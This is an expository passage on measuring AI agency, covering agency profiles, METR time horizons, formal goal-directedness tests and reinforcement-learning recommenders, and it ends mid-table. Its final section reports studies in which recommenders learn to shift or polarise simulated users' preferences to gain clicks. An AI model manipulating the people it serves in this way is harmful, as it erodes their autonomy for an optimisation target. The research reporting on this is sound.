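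| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo as having the same autonomy as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, when Claude can use tools such as a browser. AlphaGo chooses its moves without oversight, though people start and end the games and deal with technical faults. Claude scores at least as high on every other dimension, partly because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure goal complexity rather than goal-directedness, which Chan and colleagues measure. AlphaGo's single fixed objective earns it a low score on goal complexity but would earn it a very high one on goal-directedness. Whether a language-model agent ranks above a game player therefore depends partly on which of these two dimensions a researcher includes.

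The efficacy scale also has no separate place for actions that neither go through a person nor move anything in physical space. A language-model agent that deletes a company's database acts in this way, and the effect may be permanent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude a 3 because it works mainly through people, but they note that it can affect the world more directly by sending commands to other software. They also point out that new tools, memory or a different deployment can change a profile considerably, so scores for a 2024 model are not a guide to its successors.

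The Waymo car scores at least as high as every other system in the table on every dimension except generality. Claude has more generality but less autonomy and efficacy, so the two cannot be ranked against each other when generality is included. Leaving it out would make the car the most agentic system in the table, and anyone who finds that strange is probably giving weight to generality.

Chan and colleagues do not count generality as a dimension of agency. They say that systems able to work across many tasks are plausibly more useful "regardless of how agentic they are". Dung and Bent leave it out too, although Dung expects planning to go together with general intelligence. Shavit and colleagues call generality conceptually distinct from agenticness, but it still affects their scores. Their measure of goal complexity includes the range of goals a system can achieve, and their example of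 greater environmental complexity is a program that plays any board game expertly, compared with one that plays only chess. Whether to count generality matters for the wider dispute because the main argument for a break between older and newer systems rests on it, and that break could not appear as a higher score on a list that omits it.

### Adding up the scores

An agency profile describes each dimension separately, but people also want to say that one system is more agentic than another. Suppose a reviewer scores three systems from 0 to 3 on each characteristic of agency that Chan and colleagues list. The scores below are illustrative, not measured.

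| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-horizon planning | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed recommender | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| AlphaGo | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Coding agent | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 24 |

The recommender shows posts without anyone approving them and has a precise objective, but its engineers have fixed most of the procedure and it looks only a little way ahead. AlphaGo works out how to win and plans deeply, but its moves affect only the game. The coding agent, a language-model agent, can start from one vague sentence. It changes files directly, though a person may review the result before anyone uses it.

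AlphaGo and the coding agent tie when their scores are added, but the coding agent is well ahead when they are multiplied, because equal sums give a larger product when the scores are more even. Weights matter as much as the choice between adding and multiplying. If goal-directedness counts double in the sum, AlphaGo comes first with 12, and the recommender and the coding agent each get 11. If directness of impact counts triple instead, the recommender comes first with 14, followed by the coding agent with 13 and AlphaGo with 11.

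Even the numbers are partly arbitrary. A 3 means more than a 2, but nobody has shown that the distance from 2 to 3 equals the distance from 1 to 2. If the reviewer called the top level 5 instead of 3, the sums would be 12 for the recommender, 13 for AlphaGo and 11 for the coding agent. The coding agent would drop from joint first to last without any change in the systems.

Dung gives a rule that avoids weights. Taken literally, "system A has higher agency than system B" is true if A is at least equal to B on every dimension and higher on at least one. Relabelling the levels does not change the result, as long as their order stays the same. But the rule often gives no ranking. In the table, each system is higher than every other system on at least one dimension and lower on at least one, so none has higher agency than another. Dung accepts this and thinks it is not always meaningful to ask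 which of two systems has more agency.

The fourth step therefore needs a qualification. A language-model agent may have more underspecification than a recommender without necessarily having more agenticness overall. Better measurements would not determine how to weight the different characteristics, because the weights depend on the purpose of the comparison. A regulator worried about harm that happens before anyone can intervene has reason to weight directness of impact heavily, while an employer who wants to delegate work may care most about underspecification.

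### A measured degree of long-horizon performance

Researchers have quantified at least one part of the profile. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measures the length of tasks that language-model agents can complete, defining length as the time a human expert needs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using this method, from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), to approximate goal complexity.

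As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes an average (the geometric mean) of the times in which they succeed. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks, normally six times per task, and fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The curve can be written as

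P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. For an agent with h = 4 hours and b = 1, the formula predicts success on 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks.

METR counts a task as long only if nobody can easily split it into independent parts. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times. Debugging a complicated system for many hours counts as a long task, because each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. This is close to what Chan and colleagues mean by decisions that depend on one another.

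Time horizons have grown fast. The table accompanying METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave horizons of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (later in 2025). A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, too few of which are still hard for the newest models.

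These results fit a 2023 forecast by Chan and colleagues that more data and computing power would let systems act over longer horizons with less intervention, even without a major technical breakthrough. They also look like a difference of degree, since the horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. But every system on the curve is a language model, so its smooth rise doesn't show whether there was a break between language models and the systems before them.

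A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and an agent usually finishes the tasks it succeeds at several times faster. It also cannot do every two-hour task. On METR tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work. The human experts also lack the background knowledge of someone who has been on a project for months, so the recorded times probably overstate how long such a person would need. The result also depends on the set of tasks. METR's explanation of its method still gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, while the table based on the larger 2026 set gives 3 hours 34 minutes.

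In an agency profile, the horizon measures performance on long tasks, which depends only partly on planning. An agent may fail a long task because it planned badly, because it did not know a programming library, or because it made one careless mistake in a hundred steps.

AlphaGo cannot be placed on this scale. Its only input is a Go position, so it would fail all of METR's tasks, however short, and there would be no task length at which it succeeded half the time. We could not infer from this how far ahead it plans. Whole games of Go would not work as tasks either, because how long they take humans depends largely on the time limit, and the chance of success depends on the opponent.

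Someone could instead time experts on a collection of Go problems. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving, so a Go version is conceivable. But AlphaGo might solve most of the problems however long they took people, and there would again be no task length at which it succeeded 50 per cent of the time. Even if there were one, two hours of Go would not be equivalent to two hours of programming, because METR found that horizons differ widely between domains. The scores of 3 for AlphaGo's planning and 2 for the coding agent's therefore remain judgements.

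## How to test whether a system has a goal

Chan and colleagues call a system goal-directed to the degree that it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve an objective. This could describe almost anything, including a stone that rolls downhill as if someone had designed it to reach the valley. Under the philosopher Daniel Dennett's stricter test, a system has a goal only if describing it in terms of that goal helps us predict what it does.

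Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, we work from its material and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that it will do what its maker designed it to do. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, attribute beliefs and desires to it, and work out what such an agent would do. On this view, a system has a goal when attributing one makes it easier to predict, whether or not an engineer could find the goal inside it.

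Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss some of Dennett's examples in *Agents and Devices*. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws predict the parabola directly. By contrast, a mechanical description of AlphaGo's policy network, the part that proposes moves, consists mostly of a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and rules out most moves.

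### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs x and outputs y and compares two kinds of explanation. A *device* is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next output directly, given what has happened so far. An *agent* is a goal, written as a utility function u that scores outcomes, plus the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for u and makes a mistake with probability ε. The observer doesn't know in advance which device or which goal to consider, so each side is a weighted average over many candidates:

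M_d = Σ_d w_d · P(y | x, d)

M_g = Σ_u w_u · P(y | x, u)

The weights on each side add up to 1. If the observer starts with equal confidence in the two kinds of explanation, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

In the most general version, a device whose description takes ℓ bits has weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. A device that just lists everything the system did fits perfectly but gets almost no weight, because its description is so long.

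Suppose a walker stands on a long row of cells, and a marked cell lies far to its right. It takes five steps, all to the right. One hypothesis is that it is heading for the marked cell and errs one time in ten, so that each step towards the cell has probability 0.9. The rival is a device that moves left or right at random, which gives each step probability 0.5. The first hypothesis assigns the five steps a probability of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590, and the second assigns them 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031. From equal priors, the goal hypothesis rises to

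0.590 / (0.590 + 0.031) ≈ 0.95

This result strongly favors a goal, but only over a random device. A device that always tries to go right, with the same one-in-ten error rate, fits the five steps exactly as well as the goal does. If the three hypotheses start with equal probability, the probability of the goal after the five steps is only 0.49. More steps along the same row would not help separate the goal from the go-right device, because both hypotheses assign the same probability to every move until the walker reaches the marked cell. An experimenter can separate them by moving the marked cell to the walker's left.

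| Hypothesis | At the start | After five steps right | Cell moved, one step left | Two steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the marked cell | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Always goes right | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Moves at random | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

If the walker had kept stepping to the right after the move, the first two rows would have swapped places. But its two steps to the left do not rule out every device, because a rule such as "step towards the mark" predicts the whole sequence as well as the goal does.

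Orseau and colleagues tried their method in a small simulated world with walls and four coloured balloons. They moved a triangle along various paths and compared two explanations for each path. The triangle could be an agent whose goal was one of the balloons, or a device that reacted only to its last move and whatever was directly ahead. There are about 10¹⁴ such devices if each reacts in a fixed way. When the triangle ran in circles or turned at every wall, the device explanation was much more probable, although an onlooker might have said that the triangle wanted to avoid walls. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability of the agent explanation reached about 0.999. The agent explanation was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough.

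Two other paths show how much the result depends on which explanations the observer considers. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the device explanation scored 0.92, although it fitted poorly, because the agent explanation fitted even worse. When the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned to the green one, the device explanation scored higher unless the observer had included agents that can change goals.

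A system that changes its goal and a system that never had one can therefore look alike. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) addresses this by tracking an "intention quotient" for a goal over time in a mathematical model of decisions. A system shows commitment if its quotient for a goal stays high from some point onward and drops significantly only when the system believes it has achieved the goal or no longer can. In the balloon example, the triangle turned away while the magenta balloon was still within reach, so by this standard it had not committed to that balloon.

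### Changing what the actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that a method like the one in *Agents and Devices* considers only what a system actually does. In their example, a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, so a goal may describe it well, but the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider. They propose instead that an agent is a system that would change its way of choosing if its actions had different effects.

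They illustrate the definition with a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

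If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If the experimenter then puts the cheese mostly on the left, so that q = 0.1, the two figures change places, and a mouse that wants cheese will switch to left once it has learned of the change, for example over repeated trials. The figures also change places if the experimenter leaves the cheese alone and makes the ice so slippery that p = 0.25, because the mouse then usually lands on the side it did not choose. A device that follows the rule "step towards the mark" passed the earlier test, in which the marked cell moved, but it fails this second experiment because it keeps stepping towards the mark and keeps ending up farther away.

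The same kind of experiment can separate ends from means. The mouse responds to changes in the ice because its position affects whether it eats. If the experimenter delivers the cheese wherever the mouse is, a mouse that cares only about cheese stops responding to the ice. This shows that it valued position only as a means.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system, but only under strong assumptions. One is that every agent chooses optimally after each change the experimenter makes, but a slow learner might have a goal and still fail to adapt. The procedure also counts two agents as one when they share an objective, as with a person and a robot whose only aim is to satisfy that person's preferences.

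### A score for goal-directedness

The test in *Discovering Agents* gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) returns to Dennett's idea of prediction and proposes a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

The researcher first picks a decision and a utility function U that the system might be optimising. The next step is to work out what behaviour U predicts. Assuming perfect choices would be too strict, since a clumsy mouse can still want cheese, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of competence. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing else about the system. (Entropy is a measure of randomness.) For a single decision d in situation s, this gives

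π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy selects the best option more and more reliably. The score of an actual policy π is how much better the best of these models predicts it than blind guessing among n options does:

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

When there are several decisions, the researcher adds up the bracketed terms. Take a mouse that sees cheese on the left or right with equal probability and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Let U be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best prediction comes at β = ln 2, where the model also gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8. The score is then

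0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always finds the cheese scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, and so does one that always goes right, since it gets the cheese only half the time. But if the cheese were always on the right, that last mouse would score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the circumstances under study, so the score can change when those circumstances do. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because it could not fail so consistently by chance. The researchers note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

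They also computed MEG for simulated agents that cross a grid of 4 by 10 squares without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, the score of the best policy fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence of a goal. They then used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, and the score stayed between about 32 and 35 for every target size. The policies were heading for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal described them better than the official goal of reaching any target square. A researcher who names the wrong goal can therefore underestimate how goal-directed a system is.

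Testing whether a language-model agent has a goal is difficult because its users give it a different task each time. MacDermott and colleagues say that for systems that take instructions, the variables that define the candidate goal have to include the instruction. Otherwise an agent that obeys every request perfectly could appear to have no particular goal.

### The thermostat

The three methods give different results for the thermostat. Orseau and colleagues describe it as "on the knife edge". The device description ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") and the agent description ("keep the temperature close to the setting") are about equally simple, so an observer has little reason to prefer either.

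A thermostat can get the maximum MEG score. Suppose the room is too cold half the time, the heater works, and the utility function rewards the right temperature. The thermostat always takes the better of its two actions, so it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse.

Under the definition in *Discovering Agents*, a thermostat by itself is not an agent, because it would go on switching the heater on in the cold even if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But designers who had known about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, for most reinforcement learners, they count the training process as an agent because a different environment would have produced a different policy. The finished policy usually is not an agent, because it no longer changes after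 training.

By this standard, AlphaGo's policy network is not an agent after training, although it was the clearest case for the intentional stance. The two methods disagree because the intentional stance tests whether a goal summarises the behaviour well, while this standard tests whether the behaviour depends on its consequences. A language-model agent's parameters also usually stay fixed while it works, but it may adapt without retraining, because it reads the results of its commands and a user can tell it that a command now does something else. Experiments are needed to measure how reliably it adapts.

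### Choosing the frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a reference frame, which consists of four choices the observer has to make first.

One choice is where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick that we can regard either as part of the person or as part of the world. For a language-model agent, the boundary could enclose the model alone, the model and its scaffold, or the model, the scaffold and the user who sets the task.

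The researcher also chooses which variables to include, as Kenton and colleagues had already noted about their own procedure. If the diagram of the mouse includes its position but leaves out the cheese, the mouse will appear to want a particular position for its own sake.

The observer also has to decide which goals count. A utility function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Abel and colleagues add that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees". MEG needs a similar restriction on which goals count. A system that always does the same thing in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very insightful.

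The last choice is what to count as adapting. A fixed rule that turns the heating on when it is cold adapts in the sense that its output changes with its input, but not in the sense that the rule itself changes.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and offer no formal proof, but their examples make a good case that the choice of frame matters. A result that depends on a frame can still be useful. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it against the train or the ground, yet everyone who picks the same frame gets the same answer. Their claim that the choice is arbitrary is harder to accept, since some frames predict a system much better than others, and they themselves suggest that predictive power could be used to choose between frames. When we compare old and new systems, we should draw the boundary in the same way each time. Someone who included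 AlphaGo's training process but left out the language model's would find a difference that came from where they drew the boundary.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A tennis player may want to win the match, or to win it by a certain margin, and the same shots may fit either goal. They also imagine the mouse in a maze with no cheese. MEG is then zero whatever the mouse does, so a mouse that searches every corner scores the same as one that wanders about. MacDermott and colleagues present MEG as a measure of evidence, and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. This is a fair answer, but it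 means that a low score may reflect the design of the experiment more than how goal-directed the mouse is.

Rajcic and Søgaard raise a third objection, about computation. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and that depends on what the other expects it to do. Models that can represent this become exponentially harder to solve as the number of possible decisions grows. The same difficulty could arise with recommenders, because users respond to them.

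Some researchers try to avoid these problems by looking inside the system. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), Xu and Rivera define a behavioural score that divides a policy's probability under a more goal-directed way of generating policies by its probability under a less goal-directed one. They also train classifiers to detect goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that a classifier doesn't settle the level of detail either, because a researcher still has to say which goal the activity stands for.

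It is also possible to drop the goal altogether. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) uses an older measure called empowerment, the greatest amount of information that a system's next k actions could carry about what it will observe afterwards:

E_k(s_t) = max I(A_t, …, A_{t+k−1}; O_{t+k} | s_t)

Here I is mutual information, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If the mouse on the middle square can see where it ends up, and the floor is dry, a single move gives it 1 bit of empowerment. On ice with p = 0.75, it has about 0.19 bits. We can calculate these figures without guessing what the mouse wants, but they are therefore the same for a mouse that seeks cheese and one that ignores it. Empowerment measures how much difference a system's actions could make, which is closer to efficacy than to goal-directedness.

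### What a graded measure leaves open

A numerical score does not by itself show that agency comes in degrees, because a measure can be graded when the thing it detects is not. Suppose a coin is either normal or has heads on both sides, and we think the two equally likely. After four heads in a row, we should be about 94 per cent confident that it has two heads, although the coin either has two heads or doesn't. The walker's 0.95 is also a degree of confidence. MEG measures an amount of evidence too, though MacDermott and colleagues say that it suits a "gradualist" view of agents better than a yes-or-no test does.

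A follower of Dennett can answer that goals differ from coins. On Dennett's theory, to have a goal is to be easier to predict when someone attributes one, so the more the attribution helps prediction, the more the system has the goal. This position is consistent, but it assumes Dennett's theory. Someone who thinks a goal is a definite state inside a system can use the same formulas and treat the numbers as more or less reliable signs of that state.

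MEG scores are also hard to compare across systems. The largest possible score for one decision is the natural logarithm of the number of options, which is about 0.69 for a thermostat that can only switch the heating on or off and about 5.9 for a first move among the 361 points of a Go board. AlphaGo could therefore score higher than the thermostat just because it has more options. Dividing by the maximum would fix this, but a perfect thermostat and a perfect Go player would then both score 1. Even a scale without these problems would not rule out a difference in kind, since a missing property could appear as a score of exactly zero and a tipping point as a steep rise.

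Recent proposals for assessing language-model agents cover more than how well a goal fits a system's behaviour. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) score systems on five dimensions of observable behaviour, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, lists as purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence. Evaluators score purpose by testing whether the system keeps its goal when instructions are ambiguous and when someone tries to divert it. The lowest level is for systems that have no representation of a goal and only react. A thermostat would presumably belong there, although it can get the top score on MEG. Chiappetta and Mahari stress that designers influence the result, since memory, planning depth and freedom to use tools affect how far a system pursues a goal in an organised way.

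*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) connects this type of profile to Dennett's intentional stance. It grades language-model agents on five abilities, including managing context, keeping track of the interaction and revising behaviour within a session. It says that attributing beliefs requires high scores on the first two, that attributing desires requires a high score on revision, and that a low profile signals that the stance will predict poorly. This last claim may hold for language-model agents, but it isn't true in general. AlphaGo's policy network revises nothing during a game, yet "it wants to win" still predicts its moves well. Researchers can test directly whether the stance works for a given system by comparing its predictions with those of a rival mechanical account.

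The three formal measures also leave out where a goal came from. Three walkers could take the same five steps to the right for different reasons. An engineer programmed one to find the marked cell, another learned to find it because its trainers rewarded it for arriving, and the third is a hiker who likes the view from there. The Bayesian comparison gives each of them 0.95, and MEG cannot separate them either. Kenton and colleagues come closest to addressing origin, because their test includes the process that created the system, and they remark that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from that process. But the test uses it only to decide whether a system adapts, not whether the resulting goal belongs to the system or to its makers. A critic who holds that language-model agents have no goals of their own could therefore accept that they score high on all three measures.

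## Recommender systems as optimizers that act on people

A feed recommender is harder to test for goals than a mouse or a simulated triangle. Researchers can test the mouse by moving the cheese and the triangle by moving the balloon, but a recommender acts on people, and what it shows them can change what they click on later.

### How the software builds a feed

X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its "For You" feed. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports a release in January 2026, and an update followed in May. According to X's documentation (2026), the software collects posts from accounts the user follows and uses a machine-learning system to find others elsewhere on the platform. A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, then ranks them all.

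For each candidate, the network predicts how the user will react. According to codepointer, in *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, it produces 18 probabilities and one other measure, and the software combines them into a weighted sum:

score = w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂ + w₃·p₃ + …

Four of the weights are negative, so a post loses points if it is likely to make the user block someone. The network evaluates each post independently of the other candidates. Other code then lowers the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It also lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, so that one person doesn't fill the feed.

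The weights can matter as much as the predictions. Suppose one video has a 0.6 chance of a long view and a 0.02 chance of a comment, while another has chances of 0.4 and 0.1. If both weights are 1, the first video scores higher, 0.62 to 0.50. If a comment counts four times as much as a long view, the second scores higher, 0.80 to 0.68. The software then adds whatever the user does to the history it uses for its next predictions.

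This formula covers only reactions to the post itself. It has no term for whether the user will open the app tomorrow or what they will like next month. But whoever sets the weights can look at those outcomes and adjust the weights to improve them.

### The next click and the clicks after it

A *myopic* recommender maximises the immediate response, such as the next click. A long-horizon recommender maximises the total response over many steps, usually through reinforcement learning. The two can behave differently when showing an item changes the user.

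Suppose a recommender shows a user one item today and one tomorrow. The user clicks on item A with probability 0.5, and seeing it leaves the user unchanged. The user clicks on item B with probability only 0.3 the first time, but seeing it gives the user a taste for it, and the probability is 0.9 the next time. If γ is the discount factor, the weight on tomorrow's click relative to today's, the four possible sequences have these values:

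| Shown today, then tomorrow | Expected clicks | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5γ |
| A, B | 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.3γ |
| B, A | 0.8 | 0.3 + 0.5γ |
| B, B | 1.2 | 0.3 + 0.9γ |

The myopic system compares 0.5 with 0.3 and shows A on both days. A system that plans for both days shows B twice if 0.3 + 0.9γ is greater than 0.5 + 0.5γ, which is true when γ is above 0.5. If the feed never ends, the planning system loses 0.2 clicks on the first day and gains 0.4 on every later day, so it shows B whenever γ is above one third.

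The planner can change the user without being told to, and without a description of the user's tastes. Suppose engineers have records from a period when the software picked A or B at random each day. Users shown A on the first day averaged 0.9 clicks over the two days, and those shown B first averaged 1.0. An algorithm that learns from these totals will favour showing B first, although the records contain only items and clicks.

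REINFORCE, the algorithm that Gwern mentioned in connection with YouTube, learns from totals in this way. It adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction

∇J = E[ Σ_t γ^t · G_t · ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

The last factor is the change in parameters that would make action a_t more likely, and G_t is the discounted return from that step onward. So an action becomes more likely if a lot of reward followed it, including reward from much later clicks.

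The formula holds only if the policy being trained also produced the data, but companies often train on logs from an older system. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, a 2026 paper on a recommender of this type, describes the usual remedy, which is to weight the logged data. If the old system shows an item one time in ten and the new policy would show it four times in ten, each logged showing gets a weight of 4. Over three such steps the weights multiply to 64, so a few unusual sessions can dominate the training. The paper's experiments therefore multiply only a limited number of these weights.

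A myopic system can also change people. If the user in the example sees B once by accident, the system will then predict a 0.9 chance of a click on B and keep showing it. This will reinforce the new taste, though the system would never have given up a likely click to create it.

### Platforms that have used reinforcement learning

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises live tests on YouTube, reported by Chen and colleagues in 2019, that used REINFORCE in the stage that selects candidate videos. With a correction for the system recommending several videos at once, viewing time rose by 0.85 per cent compared with the control, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16 per cent. The survey describes the gain as small but real, and notes that the engineers deliberately kept the algorithm's control narrow.

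Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, has gone further and trained a recommender on whether people return to the app (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023, *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*). Eight models predict reactions such as watching for a long time, liking or commenting. At each request, a learned policy uses the user's profile and recent history to choose a weight between 0 and 4 for each prediction. The software scores each video by the weighted sum of its predictions and shows the six with the highest scores.

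The main quantity to minimise is the time users stay away:

Σ_{i≥1} γ^{i−1} · T(s_i)

where T(s_i) is the gap between the end of session i and the start of the next. The researchers compare this problem with Go, where it is also hard to say which move earned the result. They added watch time and interactions as immediate rewards to help the policy learn. They set γ to 0.95 per session, so the gap after a session ten visits later keeps about 60 per cent of its weight.

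In a live test, the researchers compared this policy with a standard search for good weights. The difference grew for about 100 days. By then, users with the learned policy opened the app 0.45 per cent more often, and there were 0.2 per cent more daily users. Next-day retention improved by only 0.053 per cent, although the researchers say that even 0.01 per cent is statistically significant on a platform of this size. Kuaishou then launched the system fully.

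Facebook's use of reinforcement-learning recommenders is less clear from the public record. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, write that Facebook has begun to integrate them. But of the two Facebook papers they cite, one presents a general platform for reinforcement learning and the other is about how often to deliver something to users.

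### Incentives in simulated users

If shifting people's interests would raise a recommender's score, the recommender has an incentive to shift them, but it may never learn to do so. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would come to act on it with enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually does. "Auto-induced distributional shift" means a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs, such as its users.

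Krueger and colleagues tested whether the training method could reveal an incentive that engineers believed they had hidden. In one experiment, a learner could cooperate or defect in each round. Cooperating took half a point from its score immediately and added a full point in the next round. With γ = 0, the learner should ignore the next round and defect, as it did under ordinary training.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although each learner still had γ = 0. A learner that had cooperated in the previous round was collecting its extra point when the learners were compared, so it was more likely to be copied. Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of each action, also cooperated persistently in three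 of five runs without this selection. Because it tended to repeat its last action, it credited cooperation with points that earlier cooperation had earned.

They also built a small news recommender that predicted which type of article a simulated user would click. Seeing an article always raised a user's interest in its topic, and users came back more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. When the researchers added population-based training, accuracy rose faster, and users' interests drifted faster and further. At equal accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused extra drift only above about 60 per cent accuracy. The experiment shows that this way of selecting among myopic predictors can increase a change that already occurs, but not that news feeds change people, since the researchers built the drift into the simulation.

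Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a recommender that used reinforcement learning directly. They call it *user tampering* when a recommender changes someone's preferences as a means to more reward. By their test, a recommender exploits user tampering if it ever recommends something different from what it would have recommended had the same training taken place with recommendations having no effect on later preferences. In the two-day example, the planner switches from B to A when the effect on the user is removed, while the myopic system shows A in both cases.

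Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, from "strong left" to "strong right", who each received 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strong-left user initially clicked on left-wing posts with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. They based this effect on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation, but greatly simplified it.

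The Q-learning recommender learned a three-phase strategy. For about the first quarter of the session, it mostly tried out centrist and left-wing posts on left-leaning users. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing posts, which they had become more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-leaning users and largely showed the centrist user the kind of posts that user already liked. The same phases appeared with users it had not been trained on.

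This can increase total clicks. If eight right-wing posts were enough to bring the strong-left user to the ceiling, showing them would lose 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 expected clicks, and fifteen later left-wing posts would gain 15 × 0.35 = 5.25. However, a crude alternative that chose at random for ten recommendations and then stayed with the most successful source collected similar rewards. Deliberate polarisation was therefore not necessary for a good score, but repeated training runs produced it.

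Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how much a long horizon adds. They represented a simulated user's preferences as a direction, like a point on a compass, and assumed that users drift towards preferences that are convenient given what the feed offers. Users whose preferences pointed in some directions chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

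The researchers evaluated each recommender in three ways. They calculated its engagement under the preferences users ended up with, then recalculated it as if users had kept their initial preferences, and again as if users had developed the preferences they would have had with random recommendations. These are average totals per simulated user:

| Recommender | Preferences it produced | Initial preferences | Preferences under random feed | Sum |
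|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
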